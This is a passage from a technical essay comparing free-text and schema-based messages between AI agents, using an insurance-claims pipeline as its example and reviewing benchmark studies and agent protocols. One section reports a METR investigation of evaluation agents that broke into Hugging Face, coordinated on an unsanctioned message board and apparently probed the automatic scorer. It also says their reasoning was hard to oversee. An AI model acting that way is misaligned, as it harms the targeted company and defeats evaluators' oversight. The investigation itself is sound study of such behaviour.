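| Whole log at once | 51.1%, 53.4% | 13.5%, 3.5% |
| One step at a time | 26.0%, 32.8% | 15.3%, 8.8% |
| Repeated halving | 30.1%, 36.2% | 16.6%, 6.9% |

Given the whole log, the model named the right agent about half the time. But on the generated systems, every method was worse than a random guess at finding the step. Averaged over all conditions, including those in which the model had the correct answer, the best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and a different method was best at finding the step, at 14.2%. Accuracy at finding the step fell close to zero for the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps.

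Newer work has improved these numbers somewhat. *DeFA* (2026) reports three sets of results for the step-by-step method on the same collection. The method named the right agent in 41% to 47% of cases and the exact step in 22% to 27%. It came within three steps of the error in 59% to 61%, but many of the generated systems' logs have ten steps or fewer, so a guess near the middle would often come that close. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues left those logs out of their own test of near misses. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o read the whole log and named the right agent in 59.8% of the hand-built system's failures, but the right step in only 6.9%. GPT-4o is an old model by now, and training a model for this task also helps. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that a model trained this way, with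 8 billion parameters, did better than larger general models.

Some of the difficulty is that a failure may have more than one decisive mistake. Suppose the insurer concludes that it should have refused claim C-2041 because the pipe had leaked for weeks. The extractor left out the corrosion, the assessor didn't ask for the invoice, and the checker passed the decision. If correcting any one of these mistakes would have led to a refusal, all three are decisive, and the rule selects the extractor's only because it came first. The insurer may reasonably care more about the checker, whose job was to catch such mistakes. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* cites several studies that describe labelling a single step as ill-posed for many failures. It also warns that the position of the label can distort scores. If most errors in a collection occur early, a program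 that always picks an early step will score well just by guessing, so scores should show the gain over such a guess.

One way to get firmer labels is to cause failures deliberately. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed runs, each made by inserting a known error into a successful run and kept only if the run then failed. This is the same kind of test as editing a message and rerunning the assessor. It shows that the inserted error caused the failure, although artificial errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

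Other researchers classify failures by type. Who&When Pro has 18 types, which cover perception, planning, verification, coordination and other problems. Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy, MAST, classifies failures over complete traces, according to *CatchBench* (2026). Types help answer questions about a whole archive, such as whether failed checks are more common than failed plans.

Zhang and colleagues also found some evidence that a poor judge can be useful across many cases. For Magentic-One, all three methods were often wrong about individual runs but correctly identified the agent responsible for the most failures. This could help a developer decide which component to repair first. But the result covers only one system, and a model inclined to blame the web-browsing agent in every run would have given the same answer.

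Free text explains at most some of these low scores. The logs already recorded which agent acted at each step. A schema for the content would not have shown which mistake was decisive, because that depends on what would have happened without it, and a validator can't determine this from the messages.

### Reading 70,000 messages

The largest published attempt to read agents' messages in bulk came after AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand the incident. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from an unsanctioned message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, many of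 them millions of tokens long. The messages had no schema because nobody had planned the message board.

The researchers first sorted the entries with regular expressions, which are patterns that a program can search for in text. This was possible because the agents had developed habits, such as starting a question with "ASK" or a request to wait with "HOLD". The categories were file fragments, questions, results, coordination, shared information and automated logs. About 82,000 of the 1.2 million entries remained unsorted, and most of those looked like stray pieces of files. Free text can evidently be regular enough for a program to sort much of it by fixed rules. But no validator had enforced the agents' habits, and METR expects that the category for automated logs is far from complete.

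To answer questions about content, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol search the transcripts twelve times. In each search, it looked for one kind of behaviour, explained why each passage it found was relevant, and rated the passage from 1 to 5. The investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits.

The model did well on a task whose answers could be verified. To estimate how complete the transcripts were, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and had the model search for the action that wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely author for six more.

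It was less reliable when it had to use judgement. It overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A sweep for deception missed examples that a later, narrower sweep found. A smaller model, which sorted messages by project, confused two categories so often that the researchers merged them. The researchers tried to check the work by hand, but the models had written more than a thousand pages of analysis, and individual messages made little sense without their context.

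The investigation's main finding about motive was that the agents seemed to attack mostly because they wanted to understand how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked, not because they wanted to steal the answers. Counts of message types could not have shown this. The researchers had to connect what the agents told one another with what they wrote in their private reasoning. Their conclusion is plausible, but it depends on stated reasons, which can be incomplete or false. It also depends on GPT-5.6 Sol's reading of the transcripts, and METR found that the model often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The error rate is unknown because nobody has correct answers about the agents' motives to check against. The messages were therefore not analyzable in the strict sense on the point that mattered most, although the researchers still learned a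 good deal from them.

Ryan Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote afterwards that there was too much material to understand without relying heavily on AI. He added that the models doing the analysis were about as capable as the agents they studied, and that there are still no good methods for overseeing the activity and aims of such "swarms".

Time and receiver fields would have saved the researchers some work. The transcripts didn't record when each action happened, so the researchers estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In tests, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by roughly nine hours. The researchers also found no reliable rule for identifying messages meant for a particular agent, and they think their count of these is much too low. OpenAI could have had its software record the times, but it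 couldn't have required a receiver field on a message board it didn't know about.

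## What is lost when a message must fit fields

The argument for structure also assumes that people can express the important questions about a pipeline in terms of fields. A developer writing a schema must choose those questions before the pipeline has settled any claims.

In claim C-2107, the storm-damaged roof, the assessor finds a date printed in the corner of the policyholder's photograph, fourteen months before the policy began. The camera's clock may have been wrong. But if the date is right, the roof was already damaged when she bought the policy, and the insurer owes her nothing. The assessor's message to the checker has five fields, and none of them can record the age of a photograph.

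### Three ways to lose an observation

The assessor may drop the observation. It writes the usual record (pay, roof, €6,800), and the validator accepts it. The checker then compares the decision with the policy wording, with no sign that the date was odd. An auditor who later suspects a run of old photographs can't count them from the records.

A receiving program can drop information too. *Postel's Law for the human-AI interface*, a developer's blog post, describes a dashboard that displayed an AI assistant's daily plans and recognized each section by its heading. Within hours of its release, the dashboard missed a request for help at the top of that day's plan. The assistant had put the request under the heading "Open ask", which the dashboard did not recognize, so it listed no decisions for the developer to make. It also showed only two of five message drafts because the assistant had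 put the other three under a different heading.

The assessor may instead force the observation into a category that doesn't fit, such as "refuse" with an amount of zero. That may be the right outcome, but the archive now lists the claim with those for roofs that the policy excludes, so anyone who counts exclusions will include it.

In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) ran a small test of what happens when a model can't use the word it would normally choose. They asked four models to label film reviews as positive or negative, then blocked both words and allowed only substitutes such as "impressive" and "disappointing". Accuracy fell by 6 to 9 percentage points, for example from 94.6% to 85.8% for Qwen3.5-4B. Every review still had a suitable substitute, so a schema with no suitable value would probably do more harm.

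If the assessor adds a sixth field for a note about the photograph, the validator may reject the whole message, including the decision and the amount. JSON Schema allows unlisted fields by default, but a developer can forbid them. Under validate and retry, the assessor will probably resend the record without the note, and unless the software keeps failed attempts, nobody can discover that the assessor noticed something in the photograph. Under constrained decoding, the assessor can't start a sixth field.

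Strict rejection can also discard good answers over trivial faults. When Nguyen and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B to answer grade-school maths problems in JSON, a program could parse only 0.2% of its replies, and the model scored 0%. With constrained decoding, it scored 86.7%. Across the models, replies often failed because the JSON came after a written explanation or was wrapped in the marks that set off code in a document. A person would have found the answer at once.

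### Making room for surprises

The insurer could change the schema by adding a field called "photo_predates_policy", with the values "yes", "no" and "not_checked". Without "not_checked", a "no" could mean that the assessor never looked. Since models read the schema, the new field also prompts the assessor to check the date on every claim, which it might not do if it were writing free text.

The new field will be empty for last year's claims. If the insurer kept the photographs, it can pay to run the assessor on them again, but otherwise the field will stay empty. The next surprise may have nothing to do with dates. Two policyholders might send the same photograph, or an invoice might come from a roofer who went out of business years ago. The insurer adds each new field after someone has already noticed a surprise by other means.

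A field is more flexible if it includes an "other" value. Suppose the schema has a field for doubts about the evidence, with four specific values and "other". If the assessor chooses "other" 40 times in a month, the count shows how often the four values fell short. To find out why, someone could read those 40 files instead of all 9,000. This works only if the assessor chooses "other" when nothing fits, instead of picking the nearest specific value.

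The dashboard's developer took this approach, making the program recognize about twenty alternative headings and display any other section as plain text at the bottom of the page. The share of unrecognized headings fell from about 15% to 5.6%, and a script now lists them so the developer can decide which to give their own category. The percentages come from one person's plans, so they are weak evidence about other systems. According to the post, an audit of old plans can't catch a kind of section that the assistant writes for the first time. The post recommends strict validation for financial data and for anything an attacker could influence. In the claims pipeline, that would cover the order to the payer.

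The assessor can already refer a claim to a member of staff. This is probably the best choice for C-2107, since it stops the payment without requiring anyone to have anticipated old photographs. But the record gives no reason for the referral, so the employee has to search the letter, the photographs and the policy for whatever seemed wrong, and could miss the date. Staff would also spend five hours a day on referrals if the assessor referred 5% of 300 daily claims and each took 20 minutes.

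All three remedies help the pipeline handle a surprise, but a program can answer questions about surprises only if the designers foresaw that kind of surprise. A free-text note could hold the assessor's remark about the date, but someone or something would then have to read the notes. The premise is therefore true of routine questions, such as how much the insurer paid for roofs, but false of many questions people ask after something has gone wrong. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, for example, the most important question was why the agents had done it, and no designer would have included a field for that.

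### The 2024 dispute over format and reasoning

Having to fill in a schema's fields while solving a problem might also make the sending model solve it less well. The record could then be valid but contain a wrong answer.

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) brought wide attention to this possibility in *Let Me Speak Freely?*. They tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks, with up to nine variations of each prompt. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76.0% when it answered in plain text and 49.3% when the prompt asked for JSON with set fields. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 86.5% to 23.4%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash stayed at 89%. When the prompt asked for JSON but did not specify the fields, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku did about as well as in plain text.

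Tam and colleagues concluded that format restrictions impair reasoning, and that stricter restrictions generally impair it more. They argued that parsing errors weren't the main cause. But they also reported that 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON answers on GSM8K failed to parse, so most of its very large drop in score may reflect broken formatting rather than worse arithmetic. Parsing failures don't explain the drop for GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose answers almost always parsed.

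Another result points to a more specific cause, the order of the fields. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of four names. When GPT-3.5 Turbo used JSON mode, a setting meant to produce valid JSON, every response put the answer before the reasoning. A model writes its tokens in order, so reasoning that comes after the answer can't improve it. On the classification tasks, which need less reasoning, JSON mode often did as well as plain text or better. Tam and colleagues suggest that limiting the possible answers prevented some mistakes.

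In *Say What You Mean*, a reply that the company .txt published in November 2024, Kurt argued that the comparison was unfair. The plain-text prompt described the task and the answer format, but one of the JSON-mode prompts told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing the fields. Kurt also objected to the use of a second model to extract the answers. On one saved set of plain-text responses, a single strict search pattern found the right answer 35% of the time, the second model 57%, and a few looser patterns 61%. The measured accuracy therefore depended heavily on the method used to extract the answers.

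Kurt then reran the three reasoning tasks with Llama 3 8B. For the letter task in JSON, he wrote a prompt that showed the fields and a worked example, with the reasoning first.

| Task | Without enforced structure | With enforced structure |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 77% | 78% |
| Last letters of four names | 73% | 77% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 41% | 44% |

The letter task had 150 questions, so a four-point gain is only six questions and could easily be luck. Kurt also works for a company that builds tools for structured output. His reruns are weak evidence that structure improves reasoning, but good evidence against a large unavoidable penalty. In the original study, the same model had scored below 10% on the letter task in JSON mode, and a better prompt raised its score to 77%. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, a later blog post, found Kurt's criticisms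 compelling but didn't dismiss the concern.

### Filling in fields too early

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) added the control that the earlier dispute lacked. It tested models on 100 hard competition maths problems. One prompt was a single line telling the model to think step by step. Another asked for JSON with fields for the problem, the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the answer. The control was a prose prompt that asked for the same analysis at similar length without imposing a format. If the long instructions caused the trouble, models should have done as badly with the prose prompt as with the JSON one.

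| Model | Short prompt | Detailed prose prompt | Detailed JSON prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

GPT-4o's score also dropped, from 56.2% with the short prompt to 44.0% with JSON. On easier problems from GSM8K, no format significantly changed the scores of any of the four models. Fan concludes that structure does harm only when a model is near its limit and has to format and reason at the same time.

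Haiku's result is easier to explain, because with the JSON prompt it hit the limit of 2,048 tokens on 49% of the problems. When Fan raised the limit to 8,192, Haiku scored 84.0%, less than five points below its score with the short prompt. GPT-4o-mini never hit the original limit, and the higher one raised its score by only two points, so its loss must have another cause.

The amount of structure mattered more than the use of JSON. With a schema that had one field for reasoning and one for the answer, Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini all did about as well as with the short prompt. When the schema had only an answer field, GPT-4o fell to 17%, presumably because it had nowhere to reason. GPT-4o-mini did even worse, at 10%, when the software forced it to answer through a tool call, and it wrote no reasoning beforehand.

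Fan's remedy is to let the model finish reasoning in ordinary language before it fills in the fields. In a separate set of runs, this raised Haiku's score from 54.3% to 82.0%, compared with 89.0% with the short prompt. GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 37.4% to 56.7%, compared with 59.6% with the short prompt. GPT-4o scored slightly higher with this method than with the short prompt, possibly because the two-phase instructions helped it organize its work.

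The claim that strong models are immune is less secure. When Fan later repeated the run with the full schema, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, compared with 93% in the original batch. Fan attributes this to a change in the service that runs the model, because Sonnet's other scores held steady. But the claim depends on this condition, so it needs another test. On 133 problems from a harder competition, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.2% with free reasoning and 91.0% with JSON, a difference of seven problems that could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

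### Constrained decoding under equal conditions

Fan enforced the fields mostly through instructions and didn't test constrained decoding. Nguyen and colleagues tested it in October 2026 on eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. They kept the prompt and the expected format the same and varied only whether the software blocked invalid tokens.

Their theoretical argument concerns the final answer, with the reasoning before it held fixed. Let P(y) be the probability that the model gives the right answer y without constraints. At each step toward y, the permitted tokens together have some share of the total probability, and Z is the product of those shares. If the schema permits y, constrained decoding raises its probability to

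P(y) / Z,

which is never less than P(y), because Z is at most 1. In the assessor's choice of damage type, for example, blocking "skylight" helps if "roof" is the right answer. But if "skylight" is right, its probability falls from 0.6 to zero. Blocking words can correct a slip, but it guarantees an error when the right value is missing.

The experiments included the letter task from the 2024 dispute. The model either reasoned inside a JSON field or reasoned in free text and then wrote its answer in JSON.

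| Model | Reasoning inside JSON, constrained | Free reasoning, then unconstrained JSON | Free reasoning, then constrained JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.0% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.8% | 42.5% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.6% | 72.0% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 88.9% | 87.6% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 93.3% | 93.9% | 95.7% |

When models could reason freely, constraining the answer helped every model in the table. Most of the gain came from requiring exactly four letters. For Llama, requiring valid JSON alone made no difference, while the four-letter rule added 17.4 points. Some corrections only changed the formatting, such as turning "H E N E" into "hene" for a scorer that accepted only exact matches. Others fixed wrong answers. In one case, the model's reasoning listed the letters o, y, a and a, but it answered "oya" without the rule and "oyaa", the correct answer, with it.

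Llama's 2.0% is weaker evidence against reasoning inside JSON than it looks, because Kurt had reported 77% for a Llama 3 8B model on the same kind of task, also in JSON. His prompt contained a worked example, whereas Nguyen and colleagues gave none in this comparison. That difference fits their conclusion that the gap between formats comes mainly from the prompt and the expected output, not from blocking tokens.

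The tasks were narrow, and the JSON was simple, with at most two fields. The models ran with their built-in thinking mode off. With it on, a model does some of its reasoning before it writes the first field. When Fan turned this mode on for Opus 4.7, the model's JSON score rose from 91.0% to 94.7%.

The claims pipeline could apply the remedy as follows.

1. The assessor reasons about the claim in plain language, without constraints.
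2. When it writes an agreed marker, the software switches on constrained decoding.
3. The assessor fills in the record, with its reasoning still available to it.

In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, this added fewer than 15 tokens per answer. A second call to convert the reasoning into JSON nearly doubled the token count.

Reasoning first doesn't solve the problem of the missing field. The assessor might write in step 1 that the photograph seems older than the policy, then have nowhere to put this in step 3. But if the software saves the reasoning with the record, the auditor can at least find the remark later.

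### Changing the format between agents

These experiments measured what happens to the model that writes the message. In a pipeline, the format also affects the model that reads it. Bai and Shi (2026), in *MAS-PromptBench*, compared three formats for messages between agents in June 2026:

- free text with no required parts;
- semi-structured messages, with labelled slots for things like status, evidence and confidence, which the agents filled in with ordinary language;
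- structured messages in a JSON-style format, with fixed fields and tighter limits on their values.

All the agents ran on Qwen3.5-9B with thinking mode off. They answered questions that required facts from several Wikipedia articles (HotpotQA) and solved programming problems (LiveCodeBench). Bai and Shi organized them in four ways, such as a chain or a coordinator with several workers, so each average below covers eight combinations of task and organization.

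They also tuned the agents' instructions with two automatic optimizers, MAS-GEPA and MAS-MIPRO, which try new instructions and keep the changed set only if it does better on 25 validation examples.

| Average score | Free text | Semi-structured | Structured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 21.1 | 18.6 | 17.9 |
| After tuning with MAS-GEPA | 22.8 | 21.0 | 22.1 |
| After tuning with MAS-MIPRO | 21.3 | 23.4 | 24.1 |

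Free text scored highest before tuning and stayed narrowly ahead with one optimizer, but scored lowest with the other. Bai and Shi emphasize that structured messages gained the most from tuning (4.3 and 6.3 points). They suggest that a shared structure helps an improvement in one agent carry over to the others. But structured messages also started lowest, so they had more room to improve.

The differences between formats are small for the amount of data. The HotpotQA scores differ by whole points and the LiveCodeBench scores by multiples of two, which suggests that the tests had about 100 and 50 questions. If so, and if chance affected each score independently, the difference between two of the averages would have a standard error of about 2.3 points. The 95% margin of error would then be about 4.6 points, which is larger than any gap between formats in the table.

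The result before tuning deserves a little more weight than this suggests, because free text beat structured messages in six of the eight combinations and tied in the other two. But the combinations reuse the same two tasks, so they aren't independent, and Bai and Shi list only one random seed. A language model also wrote the starting instructions, so one format may have started with better ones than another.

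Free text's early lead also probably did not come from how well the agents understood one another. In one of the four arrangements, the agents work separately and the software takes a majority vote, so no agent reads another's messages. Free text led structured messages there by six points on HotpotQA and four on LiveCodeBench, more than its average lead elsewhere. If the lead is real, some of it probably comes from how the format affects the agent writing the message.

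After tuning with MAS-MIPRO, structured messages lead free text by 2.9 points. Much of that lead comes from HotpotQA when all the agents could exchange messages, where the score for structured messages rose from 28 to 48. Without that combination, the lead is 1.1 points.

A test would need roughly 2,800 questions per format to reliably detect a three-point difference when scores are near 20%, or fewer if it compared the formats question by question. An insurer that settles 300 claims a day has that many cases within ten days. It could run both formats on the same saved claims and have staff review those where the decisions differ.

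## Interfaces meant for both programs and people

One message can contain both a typed record and a plain-language paragraph, and software can produce either from the other. Four designs try to serve programs and people at once.

| Design | What a program checks | What a person reads | How the two can come apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed envelope around free text | the envelope | mostly the text | the labels on the envelope don't fit the text |
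| Record with generated English | the record | the generated sentence | the sentence misstates the record |
| English with extracted fields | the fields | the original text | the extraction is wrong |
| Restricted English | the sentence, through its translation into logic | the same sentence | the reader understands it differently from the grammar |

### From KQML to today's agent protocols

The typed envelope goes back at least to KQML, a language from the early 1990s for messages between programs. Every KQML message begins with a performative, a word for the sender's speech act, such as asking a question or making an assertion. In an example from *The KQML Language*, a program asks for the price of an IBM share. The envelope gives the performative (ask-one), the receiver (stock-server) and the language of the query, and the content is "(PRICE IBM ?price)". The sender can write the content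 in any language, because KQML software ignores it except to find where it begins and ends. The software can still route the query because the envelope also labels the query's subject.

FIPA (2002), a standard from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, defines the message format of a successor, FIPA-ACL. The format has 13 fields, of which only the performative is mandatory. According to *CoordX Types* (2026), FIPA-ACL has 22 standard speech acts but no prescribed language for the content. Under the standard, the content should be in some formal language, and the receiver has to interpret its meaning. The standard also warns that the sender and the receiver may interpret a referring expression differently. In the claims pipeline, they could take "the photo" to mean different pictures if the policyholder had sent two.

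FIPA tried to define the meaning of the speech acts themselves. Under its definition, a component that sends an "inform" message intends the receiver to believe the content. A program can't check that intention, and *LAP* (2026) reports that definitions based on beliefs and intentions proved impractical to implement and verify. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) argues that such definitions don't suit independently built agents, whose internal states are hidden, and favors defining a speech act by the commitments it changes. Under that approach, a checker that approves a claim commits the insurer to pay, whatever happened inside the model, and a program can check the trace to see whether the insurer paid.

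Language models let agents communicate without a formal content language, and *G2CP* (2026) observes that agents built on them typically abandon structured protocols for natural language. Newer standards still keep the envelope. One of them is A2A, a protocol for messages between agents, which reached version 1.0 in March 2026. Its messages consist of parts, and according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the project, each part can be text, raw bytes, a web address or structured data, so a sender can put a sentence and a record in the same message.

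*A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) argues that A2A and similar protocols have inherited FIPA-ACL's weakness, because they standardize the format of messages but not their meaning. In its example, one agent sends another a valid request to book a flight, but the protocol does not ensure that they agree on what "book_flight" involves or what "New York" refers to.

The sample schema in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* continues the tradition, since its eight message types are performatives modelled on FIPA-ACL. Here is a message that fits it, about the storm-damaged roof in claim C-2107:

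```
{
  "message_id": "M-90412",
  "conversation_id": "C-2107",
  "sender": "checker",
  "receiver": "payer",
  "performative": "inform",
  "content": "The policy covers this roof. Hold until the photo is dated.",
  "metadata": { "decision": "approve", "amount": 6800 }
}
```

A validator can confirm that "inform" is one of the eight performatives, but not that the sender believes the content, which the guide's definition of "inform" still requires. It also has no rule that compares the content with the metadata, so the message is valid even though acting on the decision field would release €6,800 and acting on the text would hold it back.

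### Generating English from a record

One way to prevent such a conflict is to have the component write only the record and let software generate the English from it, using a fixed template or a language model.

A template for the assessor's record might be "Pay €[amount] for storm damage to the [damage type]." The same record always produces the same sentence. With three decisions and eight damage types, there are only 24 sentences apart from the amounts, so a person can read them all before the insurer uses the template. That review matters because a template can be wrong. The assessor's record has a field for the damaged part of the house but none for the cause. If a falling chimney had broken the roof, the template would produce a false sentence about a storm from a correct record.

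A model's summary is more useful for a whole run. It could reduce twelve messages to two sentences and leave out a date that the extractor later corrected. But the model may write that "the photographs confirmed the damage" when no record contains a reason. Nobody can review its sentences in advance, so the insurer would have to check samples, as it does for other models that read the archive. People may also trust the summary too readily, which is one possible explanation for the high agreement among users of DiLLS.

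Neither method can recover what the record left out, such as the date on the photograph.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting models to tools. *Tools* (2026), the part of its specification that covers tools, lets a tool return structured data together with text. If the tool has an output schema, the data must conform to it, but the schema doesn't cover the text. One example returns the records of two users along with an English sentence that names Alice and Bob. If the sentence left out Bob, the result would still satisfy the schema, but someone reading only the text wouldn't learn about him.

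Model Context Protocol's *Structured Output*, the documentation for a Python library, explains that the model sees only the text, while the data is for the application around the model. If the text omitted Bob, one of two users in the data, the model would therefore proceed as though there were one user, while the application would display two. The library guards against this by producing both the text and the data from a single value. Developers who need more control can build the result themselves, but they must then keep the text and data consistent.

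The text the library generates automatically isn't always plain English. For a weather report with several fields, the library gives the model the same fields as JSON text. This ensures that the two forms match, but having both doesn't help a human reader.

### Extracting fields from English

In the opposite approach, the component writes ordinary English, and a second program or model fills in the fields. An assessor that reasons in prose before completing its record does something similar.

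The main advantage is that the insurer keeps the original text. Suppose the insurer learns in June that some policyholders have been sending old photographs. If the assessor mentioned the photographs' dates in its paragraphs, a model could use those paragraphs to fill in a new field for every claim since January, without examining the photographs again.

Extraction is the weak point. From the sentence "Pay €6,800 once someone has dated the photo", a model could extract the decision "pay" and drop the condition. Even if a model gets each of three fields right 98% of the time, about 18 of the 300 daily claims will have at least one wrong field, assuming errors are independent.

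A developer can make these errors easier to find by requiring the model to quote the words that support each value. A program can check that the quoted words appear in the text, but not whether they support the value. A person can usually judge that in a few seconds. For example, a reader who sees "Pay €6,800 once someone has dated the photo" next to the value "pay" can tell that the value leaves out the condition.

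### Restricted English and logic

With a restricted English, the program and the person can use the same sentence. Its grammar allows only some English sentences and gives each of them exactly one translation into logic. An insurer might have this rule:

> If a photo of a claim is older than the policy then the assessor refers the claim.

Software could translate it as

∀c ∀p [ (Claim(c) ∧ PhotoOf(p, c) ∧ Older(p, policy(c))) → Refers(assessor, c) ],

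which applies the rule to every claim c and every photo p. A program can then test the trace against the rule, provided that the records include the photo's date. It can also compare rules with one another. Suppose another rule is "The assessor pays every roof claim under €10,000." Claim C-2107 falls under both. If the program knows that the assessor can't pay and refer the same claim, it can report the conflict before any such claim arrives.

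A reader may understand a sentence differently from how the grammar defines it. For example, most people would assume that "The checker rejects a claim with an old photo" means that the claim includes an old photo. But the grammar might attach every phrase beginning with "with" to the verb, in which case the sentence means that the checker uses an old photo to reject the claim. Software can reduce this risk by showing the author a paraphrase of its interpretation to confirm.

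An exact translation also doesn't show the reader what a rule allows. In the experiment by Siu and colleagues, people judged formal specifications no more accurately when they were written in English than when they were written as formulas. Restricted English may still help people with the easier task of reading a single rule.

The case for a simple grammar rests on a principle from computer security, described in *CoordX Types*, that an input language should be no more powerful than its task requires. Beyond a certain class of grammars, no general method can decide whether two parsers (programs that work out a sentence's structure) always agree. If the insurer and an outside auditor each had their own parser, they would want to prove that both interpret every rule the same way.

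Attempto Controlled English is a well-known restricted language from the 1990s. Jin (2025) judges in *FASTRIC* that such languages sacrificed naturalness and failed to scale. In Jin's approach, a designer instead uses ordinary English to describe a dialogue as a state machine, a set of states with rules for moving between them. A language model interprets the description and carries out the dialogue, and the trace shows whether the model followed the rules.

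Jin tested this with a mathematics tutor for small children. The tutor first asks the child to choose easy or hard problems. It then asks a question, evaluates the answer, and offers another problem or a change of level. Jin compared four versions of the prompt, from a brief description to numbered steps with commands such as "MUST". Three models each ran every version 20 times, with a fixed script for the child's replies.

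The dialogue had 21 turns, and a tutor's score was the share it completed before its first mistake. A tutor that first went wrong on turn 11 scored 10/21, or 0.48, however well it might have done on later turns.

| Model | Brief | More detailed | Separate states | Most detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ChatGPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Phi4-14.7B | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

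DeepSeek-V3.2 made no mistakes in 60 runs with the three more detailed prompts, so a model can follow a procedure in English very reliably. ChatGPT-5 did worst with the most detailed prompt. In some runs it made the sort of error people expect from a strict validator, rejecting the child's reply "more" because the prompt had "MORE" in capitals.

Jin concludes that the right amount of detail depends on the model. The results fit that conclusion, but they cover one short dialogue and three models, which Jin tested in November 2025. The prompts also differed in content, not only in detail. The brief one has no instruction for the tutor to evaluate the answer, and neither of the two least detailed prompts covers an unclear reply such as "yes". The scoring still required the right behaviour in both cases, so a model could lose points by following the English text exactly.

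Jin scored all 240 runs by hand. A program could easily have checked the order of typed state changes, but a person has to judge whether the tutor asked an easy question or gave away the answer. The prompt makes the intended procedure clear to people, but unlike restricted English, it doesn't give a validator a formula to test.

### When the field and the text disagree

In message M-90412, the decision field is "approve", but the text reads "Hold until the photo is dated." The insurer could have the pipeline act on the field, act on the text, or stop and ask a person.

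If the payer acts on the field, it transfers €6,800 at once. This rule is simple and always gives the same result, but here it discards the checker's only warning. If the payer acts on the text, a model has to interpret the text first. The payment would then depend on free text, including any instruction an attacker had managed to insert. If the payer stops, an employee has to look at the claim.

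The best choice depends on the cost of each mistake and on how often the field is right. Suppose the insurer can't recover a wrong payment, an unnecessary delay costs it €50, and an employee needs 20 minutes, or €15, to settle the matter correctly. Let q be the probability that the field is right when the two disagree. The expected costs are:

- (1 − q) × €6,800 for acting on the field
- q × €50 for acting on the text
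- €15 for stopping

For a payment like this one, stopping is the cheapest rule if the field is right between 30% and 99.8% of the time. Below that range, acting on the text is cheaper, and above it, acting on the field is cheaper. If the decision only determined which employee saw the claim first, a mistake would cost almost nothing, and the pipeline could act on the field.

But the pipeline can stop only for a mismatch that it detects, and no validator can reliably detect one in free text. Suppose a model compares the two parts of every message to the payer, catching 90% of mismatches and raising a false alarm on 2% of the other messages. If 1% of 300 daily claims have a mismatch, the model will stop about nine claims a day, six of them needlessly. Handling all nine takes an employee almost three hours. About once every three days, the model will miss a mismatch, and the payer will act on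 the field because that is the only part it can use.

This is why the insurer has to declare one form authoritative even if it stops for every mismatch it finds. Without such a rule, each receiver follows whichever part it uses. The payer could transfer the money while a staff member who has read the text tells the policyholder that the payment is on hold. An auditor couldn't say which of them had made a mistake, since both followed the message. Cheques raise the same problem because they give the amount in both words and figures. In many countries, the words legally prevail if the two differ.

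The part of the message declared authoritative also has to be the part the receiver uses. Declaring the text authoritative achieves nothing if the payer can't read it. If the receiver is a model, the insurer can test which part it follows by changing one part of the message at a time and rerunning the model.

Preventing the mismatch is better still. The checker may have written "hold" in the text because the decision field had no such value. A2A has a task state for this situation, "input-required", which means the agent needs more information before it can continue. If the insurer adds "hold" to the checker's choices, along with a field for what is missing, the payer can act on it without reading any English. The insurer could find other values the schema lacks by checking a log of past mismatches.

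### Choosing a design for each hand-off

The insurer can use different designs at different points in the pipeline. The table gives a reasonable choice for each of four hand-offs, assuming 300 claims a day and 15 referrals to staff.

| Hand-off | Who acts on the message | Can the insurer undo the act? | Messages a day | Design | Authoritative part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor to assessor | a model | yes, until it pays | about 300 | free text in a typed envelope | the text |
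| Assessor to checker | a model | yes, until it pays | about 300 | reasons in text, then a record | the record |
| Checker to payer | a program | often not | under 300 | a record, with a sentence from a template | the record |
| Assessor to staff | a person | usually | about 15 | free text with a claim number and a category | the text |

The extractor's message needs room for unexpected details, such as the corrosion in claim C-2041. A poor paragraph does limited harm, because the assessor can ask for more and no money has been paid. The insurer can extract fields later for its statistics. Writing the message as a paragraph also lets instructions hidden in a policyholder's letter reach the assessor. An insurer that worried more about attacks than missing details would use the narrow types that Jacob and colleagues tested and send unusual claims to staff.

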